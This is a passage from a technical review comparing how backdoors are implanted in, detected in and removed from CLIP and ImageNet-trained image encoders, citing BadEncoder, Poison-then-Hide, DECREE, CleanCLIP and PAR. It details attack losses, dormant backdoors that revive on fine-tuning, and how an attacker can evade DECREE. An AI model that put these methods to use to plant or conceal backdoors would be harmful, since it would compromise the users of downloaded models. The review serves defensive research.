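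Carlini and Terzis saw the same contrast, which the previous section suggested could be caused by rare target concepts. Rarity can't be the only cause, because bananas are common in CC3M. Ordinary triggers don't always fail with a linear classifier either, since they worked for some of the targets that Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained their encoders on poisoned data from the start, while Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained encoder with a very low learning rate, which may have moved the triggered images less far in the feature space.

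A high zero-shot ASR for CLIP therefore can't be compared with the ASR of a classifier on an ImageNet encoder, because the same poisoned CLIP can seem almost completely vulnerable or almost immune depending on where its class vectors come from.

### Which parts of CLIP carry the trigger

Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can split the final image vector into contributions from individual components:

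$$u\approx\sum_{l,h}a_{l,h}+\sum_l b_l$$

Here $a_{l,h}$ comes from attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $b_l$ comes from that layer's MLP, a small network that processes each patch's vector separately. The sum is approximate because it leaves out the starting vector and the final rescaling.

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare triggers. Local patches mainly affected attention heads, mostly in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their usual roles, such as representing colour or location.

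These results can be reconciled with those of Karayalçin and colleagues, who could flip a ViT's prediction by adding the trigger's direction in the earliest layers. A component can influence the output indirectly, by changing what later layers receive, but the sum attributes the change only to the component that adds it directly to the image vector. A patch trigger can therefore enter early and still show up mainly in the last layer's heads.

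*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on clean CIFAR-10 and another on a version poisoned with a BadNets trigger, then described in words what each attention head responded to. Adding the trigger to an image changed these descriptions in the backdoored copy but left them largely unchanged in the clean one, so the large shift came mostly from training on poisoned data rather than from CLIP's original response to the trigger. Word descriptions are coarse, though, and could miss a small shift that a linear probe would detect.

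Once the backdoor is in place, the trigger can override the rest of the image. Plots in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) show that triggered images in a backdoored CLIP model cluster around the trigger pattern, regardless of their original content.

### Changes to images without the trigger

Poisoning can also move clean images. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, measure this drift as the difference between the vectors from a backdoored and a clean encoder, $\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$. Near the target concept $x_0$, they approximate it by

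$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small change in meaning and the matrix $J$ describes how the drift varies with it. If $J$ has only a few strong directions, the backdoor stretches or squeezes related concepts along those directions and leaves unrelated ones mostly alone.

Most of this evidence comes from text encoders. After an attack that tied a trigger to black-and-white pictures, ordinary prompts asking for that style drifted 9.4 times as much as unrelated prompts. For an attack that targeted "dog", the ratio was only 1.5.

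Their one test on an image encoder used a ResNet-18 trained on images alone, with the lorikeet as the target. Clean images of other birds drifted more than unrelated images, and even slightly more than images of lorikeets. In a two-dimensional plot, the clean encoder spread the birds out, while the poisoned encoder squeezed them into a narrow band towards the target. Overall clean accuracy might not reveal this, since related classes are a small part of most test sets.

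The comparison with unrelated images is weaker than it looks because Chen and Zhu first rotated one feature space to match the other as closely as possible on unrelated images, which by itself makes such images appear to drift less. Two encoders trained on clean data would also represent similar birds somewhat differently, and comparing them would show how much drift is normal. The result also can't be carried over to CLIP's image encoder, which has a different training objective.

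### Does cosine matching amplify small triggers?

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy argue that because CLIP relies on cosine similarity, even small or natural-looking triggers can cause disproportionately large shifts in its feature space. If so, even a clean CLIP would be more vulnerable than an ImageNet encoder.

The mathematics gives little support for this. Let $u$ and $u'$ be an image's unit-length vectors without and with the trigger, $v_y$ the vector of the correct caption and $v_t$ that of the target caption. The target overtakes the correct caption when

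$$(u'-u)\cdot(v_t-v_y)>u\cdot(v_y-v_t)$$

The right-hand side is the correct caption's lead before the shift. As with any linear classifier, a small shift is enough to change the prediction if this lead is small or if the shift points straight at the target. Scaling vectors to length 1 doesn't enlarge the shift in general. If the trigger adds $\delta$ to an unscaled vector $g$, the scaled vector moves by roughly the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $g$, divided by the length of $g$. CLIP's low temperature exaggerates differences in probability but doesn't change which caption scores highest. It could affect how quickly the model learns a trigger during training.

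The experiments don't test the claim either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured how far the vector moves when they mask one part of an image, but they used encoders already fine-tuned on 10% poisoned data, which teaches the encoder to react strongly to the trigger. They did not compare CLIP with an encoder trained without cosine similarity, or measure the same triggers on a clean CLIP.

### What to measure in a clean encoder

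A measurement can predict vulnerability only if it is taken on the encoder before the attack. For a fixed trigger, it could be how far the trigger moves images in the clean feature space. For an attacker who optimises the trigger, the patch search by Liang and colleagues suggests measuring how close a patch of a given size can bring clean images to photographs of the target class. This needs no captions, so it would work on ImageNet encoders as well as on CLIP. Both distances would have to be compared with the normal spread within a class.

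The entanglement ratio could be adapted by adding the trigger to images from many classes, running them through the clean encoder and counting how often they appear among the neighbours of target-class images. A high count would indicate that the trigger already resembles the target class to the encoder, although such an encoder might misclassify triggered images even without a backdoor.

CLIP's training on captions gives a specific reason to expect it to be more vulnerable when the trigger is a printed word. Earlier work that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite found that words written in an image can override the object it shows. An encoder trained on ImageNet labels has much less reason to connect the written word "banana" with the fruit. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured an ASR of about 95% in their own tests of printed words, but they describe fine-tuning the encoder on poisoned images for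 every type of attack, so this figure can't be attributed to the clean encoder. Testing an untouched CLIP and an untouched ImageNet encoder on the same images of objects with printed words on them would show how much of the effect exists before any poisoning.

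## Tampered encoders: implanting, detecting and removing a backdoor

Attacks that edit an already trained encoder have implanted backdoors about equally well in CLIP and in an ImageNet encoder, at least with a large, plain trigger. The encoders differ more in whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, whether a scan finds it, and how much accuracy the user loses by removing it. CLIP does better on some of these and worse on others.

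### What BadEncoder optimises

BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, fine-tunes a clean encoder $g$ into a tampered one, $g'$. The attacker needs a photograph $r$ of the target class, such as a truck, and a set $D$ of unlabelled images, which need not come from the encoder's training data. The victim's own data and training stay untouched. With $T(x)$ again standing for image $x$ with the trigger on it, the loss for one photograph is

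$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(g'(T(x)),g'(r)\big)-\lambda_1\cos\big(g'(r),g(r)\big)-\frac{\lambda_2}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(g'(x),g(x)\big)$$

The sum on the left trains the encoder to give triggered images the same vector as the truck photograph, and the sum on the right trains it to leave the vectors of clean images unchanged. The middle term keeps the truck photograph's vector where the clean encoder put it, so that a classifier trained later still labels it a truck.

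All three terms of the loss matter. On a small ResNet-18, the full loss gave an ASR of 99.7%, compared with 59% without the middle term. Without the term for clean images, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50% and the ASR fell to 9%, because the classifier no longer recognised the truck photograph.

Jia and colleagues then attacked two public encoders. One was Google's, trained on ImageNet without labels by SimCLR, and the other was OpenAI's CLIP. The trigger was a white square in the corner that covered 5% of the image. The tasks were traffic signs, house numbers (SVHN) and STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles:

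| Encoder | Classifier | Task | Clean accuracy, before and after tampering | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, tampered encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (SimCLR) | Trained | Traffic signs | 76.5%, 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.93% |
| ImageNet (SimCLR) | Trained | STL-10 | 95.7%, 95.7% | 10.2% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet (SimCLR) | Trained | SVHN | 72.6%, 73.8% | 32.3% | 99.93% |
| CLIP | Trained | Traffic signs | 82.4%, 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.33% |
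| CLIP | Trained | STL-10 | 97.1%, 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.81% |
| CLIP | Trained | SVHN | 70.6%, 70.3% | 20.8% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | Zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.8%, 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.82% |
| CLIP | Zero-shot | STL-10 | 94.6%, 92.8% | 10.1% | 99.96% |
| CLIP | Zero-shot | SVHN | 11.7%, 11.2% | 53.6% | 100.00% |

With trained classifiers, the ASRs of the two encoders never differ by more than 0.4 points, although the encoders were not attacked in exactly the same way. For the ImageNet encoder, the attacker used 1% of ImageNet as the set $D$. CLIP's training data is not public, so the attacker used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 instead, with a learning rate a hundred times lower.

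The figures for clean encoders include images that already belong to the target class. These make up a tenth of STL-10, so the white square had practically no effect on either clean encoder there. For SVHN with trained classifiers, the target was the digit one, the most common in the dataset, which partly explains the high figures in those rows. Zero-shot CLIP barely recognizes house numbers, so its 100% on SVHN means little.

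### Whether the encoder matters to this attacker

Other experiments by Jia and colleagues suggest that the choice of encoder can still matter when the trigger is small. They trained two ResNet-18s with SimCLR, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on the larger STL-10. To reach a high ASR on traffic signs, the attack needed a trigger of about 10×10 pixels on the CIFAR-10 encoder but only 3×3 pixels on the STL-10 encoder. The two encoders had the same architecture and training method, so the difference must come from the pre-training images. Nobody has published the same test for CLIP and an ImageNet encoder.

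A more accurate encoder also makes the attack more likely to work with a randomly chosen reference photograph $r$. With three different truck photographs as $r$, the ASR on STL-10 was 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, because the classifier recognised only one of the three as a truck. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker can easily make up for a less accurate encoder by using several photographs.

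An attacker who controls the encoder's weights still can't make every trigger work. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) replaced BadEncoder's white square with either WaNet's slight warping or a faint pattern that differs from image to image. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, both triggers had an ASR of about 10%, no better than chance. The researchers suspect that without a target label, training can't easily link such inconspicuous changes to the target. WaNet does work on CLIP when the attacker fine-tunes with false captions, possibly because the captions provide a fixed target to train toward. This is only a guess, because the image sizes and networks also differed between the experiments.

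*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* reports an average ASR of 2.2% for BadEncoder on CLIP, which conflicts with the table. Jia and colleagues chose a very different learning rate for CLIP, so the attack may need tuning for each encoder. If so, a failure could be due more to the settings than to CLIP.

### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

In the BadEncoder experiments, the encoder stayed frozen after its release. Users who fine-tune the whole encoder often erase a backdoor without knowing it. In one older attack, the attack success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer.

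*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user's own fine-tuning reactivates a hidden backdoor. The attacker plants the backdoor and then trains the encoder to stop reacting to the trigger. This suppression is shallow, and ordinary fine-tuning on clean data undoes it. The attacker has to guess what kind of task the user has in mind and collect some similar images.

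The evaluation included a flip rate as well as the usual attack success rate (ASR). The flip rate excludes images of the target class and counts only those whose prediction changes to that class when the trigger appears. The difference matters in two-class tasks such as tumour detection, where one older attack had an ASR of 57% but a flip rate of 2%.

On a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels, the new attack's flip rate after fine-tuning was 87% for aerial photographs and 72% for tumour detection, even though the attacker's images and the user's came from different datasets or hospitals. The best older attack reached 18% and 63%. On CLIP, the new attack beat the best older one by 48 points for aerial photographs and 17 for tumour detection.

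Overall, CLIP was harder to backdoor than the ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning changes CLIP's features more. That would fit with the loss of robustness Hwang and colleagues saw after fine-tuning CLIP on small datasets. If this explanation is right, the instability that makes CLIP fragile in ordinary use also makes it harder for an attacker to predict.

The comparison is confounded by differences in training and architecture. This CLIP was a ViT-B/16 already fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, so it had learned from both captions and labels, and the other encoder was a convolutional network. The result is still evidence against the idea that CLIP is the easier target for every kind of attack.

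### Scanning 444 encoders

A user who downloads a tampered encoder never sees the attacker's data, so they can't search it for outliers. Scanning a finished classifier for triggers is unreliable, and zero-shot CLIP has no trained classifier to scan. Feng and colleagues therefore built DECREE, which examines the encoder itself.

DECREE relies on the fact that a backdoor gives all triggered images nearly the same vector. In a tampered encoder trained on CIFAR-10, two random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect:

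$$\min_{m,\Delta}\|m\|_1\quad\text{such that the average of }\cos\big(g(x'_p),g(x'_q)\big)\text{ exceeds }0.99$$

Here $x'_p$ and $x'_q$ are two images with the pattern $\Delta$ pasted on through the mask $m$, as in the search for the accidental backdoor in CC3M. A clean encoder gives unrelated images similar embeddings only if the pattern covers much of the image, so DECREE flags an encoder if the mask's values sum to less than a tenth of the maximum possible.

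Feng and colleagues tested 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders:

| Original training | Network | Attacker's target | Backdoored encoders found | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images only | ResNet-18 | Image | 90 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, images only | ResNet-34 | Image | 90 of 90 | 0 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, images only | ResNet-50 | Image | 45 of 45 | 0 of 15 |
| ImageNet, images only | ResNet-50 | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
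| CLIP | ResNet-50 | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | Caption | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

When the target was an image, detection was perfect for both the ImageNet encoder and CLIP, both of which used a ResNet-50. The three misses were CLIP models whose target was a set of captions about the digit one. Feng and colleagues explain that triggered images cluster less tightly when several captions serve as targets at once. A slightly higher threshold would have caught these models too.

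Unusually, this comparison holds architecture fixed, but the encoders' training overlaps. Before the attacks, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their CLIP encoder on ImageNet with SimCLR, which made it more similar to the ImageNet encoder than OpenAI's original is. The samples are also small. Even if DECREE wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean CLIP encoders, it would have a 7% chance of flagging none in a sample of 12.

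For image targets, the test included only strong attacks, on encoders with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%. DECREE missed a trigger spread over the whole image. An attacker who knows about DECREE can also evade it, though this weakens the attack. Making triggered images less alike hid the backdoor in a CIFAR-10 encoder but cut the ASR from 99.7% to 69.9%.

DECREE is also one of six defences that did not reliably stop the attack by Jin and colleagues. A seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected the dormant backdoor and repaired the model, but it works only on CLIP. CLIP users therefore had a defence against this attack that ResNet-50 users lacked.

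### Harder to repair, easier to flag

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) compared backdoor detection and repair on CLIP and a ResNet-18. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning both models on poisoned ImageNet images, and gave the defender a small share of trustworthy images with correct labels.

Their repair method retrains the model on the trusted images and pushes the average vector of each class away from its position in the poisoned model, while keeping the weights close to their old values. This is meant to break the trigger's link to the target class, because no trusted image depends on that link. They counted a model as repaired if the ASR was at most 5%, and normally allowed a loss of 2 points of clean accuracy.

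To detect a backdoor, the method searches, for each class, for a trigger that fools the suspect model but not the repaired copy. Comparing the two models helps rule out the many patterns that can fool any network, even a clean one.

A defender with 1% of ImageNet as trusted data failed to remove most backdoors from CLIP within the 2-point limit, and removing them fully meant losing up to 8 points. But the defender could reliably detect that CLIP had a backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum conclude that backdoors in larger models trained on more data are harder to remove and easier to detect.

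Using 1% of the data did not fully repair the ResNet-18 either, so it differs from CLIP only in degree. Three attacks that changed labels kept an ASR of 20% to 48%, and reducing the ASR of all six attacks to 5% or less required 2.5% of the data.

Captions may have nothing to do with it. Lukas and Kerschbaum also ran the three label-changing attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Detection AUC, CIFAR-10 | Detection AUC, ImageNet | ASR after repair, CIFAR-10 | ASR after repair, ImageNet |
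|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.76 | 0.97 | 3% | 20% |
| Adaptive blend | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0% | 44% |
| Adaptive patch | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0% | 48% |

Both repairs used 1% of the training data. The backdoor was easier to detect and harder to remove on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as it was in CLIP compared with the ResNet-18. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models were both ResNet-18s trained on labels, so this pattern can arise without CLIP's caption training or vision transformer. The poison rate was about three times as high on ImageNet, which could account for some of the difference between the two datasets.

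The results above are for an attacker who can only poison data. Lukas and Kerschbaum also tested an attacker who controls the training and confines the backdoor to a small part of the network's weights. On the ResNet-18, this backdoor kept an ASR of at least 75% after repair with 5% trusted data, and the detection AUC was at most 0.66. They did not report results for this attack on CLIP, so the detectability of data-poisoning backdoors in CLIP may not carry over to a deliberately tampered release.

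### Cleaning CLIP with image-caption pairs

A user with clean image-caption pairs can try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the encoder on them. CleanCLIP combines the ordinary CLIP loss with a loss that matches each image to a heavily distorted copy of itself and each caption to a reworded version. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, found that this works against triggers made of random noise but much less well against stripes, triangles or printed text, which the distortions do not resemble.

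Their own method, PAR, uses no heavy distortions. It fine-tunes the model to move its vectors away from those of the poisoned model, while the CLIP loss restores the match between images and captions. For images, the distance is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-u_i^{\text{pois}}\|^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(u_i,u_i^{\text{pois}})$$

where $u_i$ is the current vector of image $i$ and $u_i^{\text{pois}}$ its vector in the poisoned model. The same formula applies to captions. PAR stops pushing once $S$ exceeds 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about $-0.08$. The new vectors are then roughly at right angles to the old ones.

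Singh and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's models by fine-tuning them on 400,000 pairs, of which 2,000 had a trigger and a caption about bananas. They cleaned them with 250,000 other pairs. The ASRs in zero-shot classification on ImageNet were:

| Trigger | ResNet-50, poisoned | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, poisoned | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
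| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Noise over the image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Stripes over the image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Printed text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
| Optimised patch (Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP) | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% | 95.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

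With captions and pre-training data held fixed, neither architecture is consistently easier to clean. PAR left a higher ASR on the ViT than on the ResNet for the striped patch, triangles and printed text, but a lower one for the noise patch and the optimised patch. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since results for the striped patch on the ResNet had a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs. Singh and colleagues also chose PAR's settings using the ResNet and the striped patch, which may have put the ViT at a slight disadvantage.

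PAR lowered both models' clean accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Most of that drop is unrelated to the backdoor, because PAR also lowered the accuracy of a clean ResNet-50 CLIP by 5 points. The 8-point drop that Lukas and Kerschbaum report for CLIP might also include a loss that would occur without a backdoor, which would make it a poor measure of how deeply the backdoor is embedded.

On the larger ViT-L/14, PAR completely removed the backdoor triggered by the striped patch and cut the attack success rate of the printed-text trigger from 99% to 17%, but accuracy fell by about 8 points. Those tests used larger images and a higher poison rate. On SigLIP, the attack success rate stayed above 30% for both triggers.

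Clean pairs are expensive to collect, but generated images can replace real ones. Cleaning the ViT-B/32 with 500,000 synthetic pairs reduced the striped patch's attack success rate to 3.7%, compared with 50.1% after cleaning with 250,000 real pairs. Clean accuracy was 6 points lower.

### A removal method for both kinds of encoder

PAR needs captions, so it can't clean an encoder trained on images alone. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works with the encoder's original training loss, whatever it is.

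It exploits a symmetry of neural networks. If one reorders the neurons in a layer and adjusts the connections to match, the network computes exactly the same function with different weights. The method makes such a reordered copy, chosen to be as unlike the original as possible, and then trains a curve of networks between the two:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_{\text{orig}}+2t(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{mid}}+t^2\,\theta_{\text{copy}},\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

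Only $\theta_{\text{mid}}$ is trained, using a small set of clean examples. Both ends of the curve contain the backdoor, but a network near the middle has learned to handle clean images, and nothing in its training preserves the response to the trigger. Its clean accuracy drops somewhat, so another curve leads back towards the original network to recover it.

Peng and colleagues report that this procedure removes backdoors from encoders trained with SimCLR as well as from CLIP. Applying it to CLIP and an ImageNet encoder, with the same architecture and number of clean images for both, could therefore show whether CLIP is really harder to repair.

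### The same checkpoint in different uses

A tampered encoder can be dangerous in one application and harmless in another. Feng and colleagues backdoored an encoder, using a photograph of the digit one as the target. A classifier for house numbers built on it had an ASR of 100%. The target class did not exist in the classifiers for traffic signs and STL-10.

This also affects detection. Neural Cleanse, a scanner for finished classifiers, gave the house-number classifier a suspicion score of 2.18, just above its threshold of 2, and did not flag the other two. A user who tests only a traffic-sign classifier would conclude that the encoder is clean. Testing a house-number classifier can also miss the backdoor, since Jia and colleagues got a score of 1.34 for a similar one, below the threshold.

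With CLIP, the attack's success can depend on the task even when the target stays the same. Singh and colleagues tested their models in zero-shot classification and in caption retrieval, where the attack succeeds if a caption about the target is among the top five for an image. The poisoned ViT-L/14 with the striped patch had an ASR of 100% in classification and 23% in retrieval.

After cleaning, the difference can reverse. PAR reduced the ASR for the triangles on the ViT-B/32 to 16% in classification, but it was still 92% in retrieval. The model ranked the right caption first for 43% of clean images but only 2% of images with the triangles. Testing the cleaned model only on ImageNet would have missed most of the backdoor's remaining effect.

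Many vision-language systems take only CLIP's image encoder and connect it to a language model. Singh and colleagues say their backdoors are not effective in such systems because the text encoder is missing. This fits Liang and colleagues' tests, in which only their own BadCLIP patch fooled a linear probe. BadEncoder, which targets a photograph instead of a caption, also worked with trained classifiers. Leaving out the text encoder therefore protects against some backdoors in CLIP, but not against those that move triggered images close to real photographs of the target.
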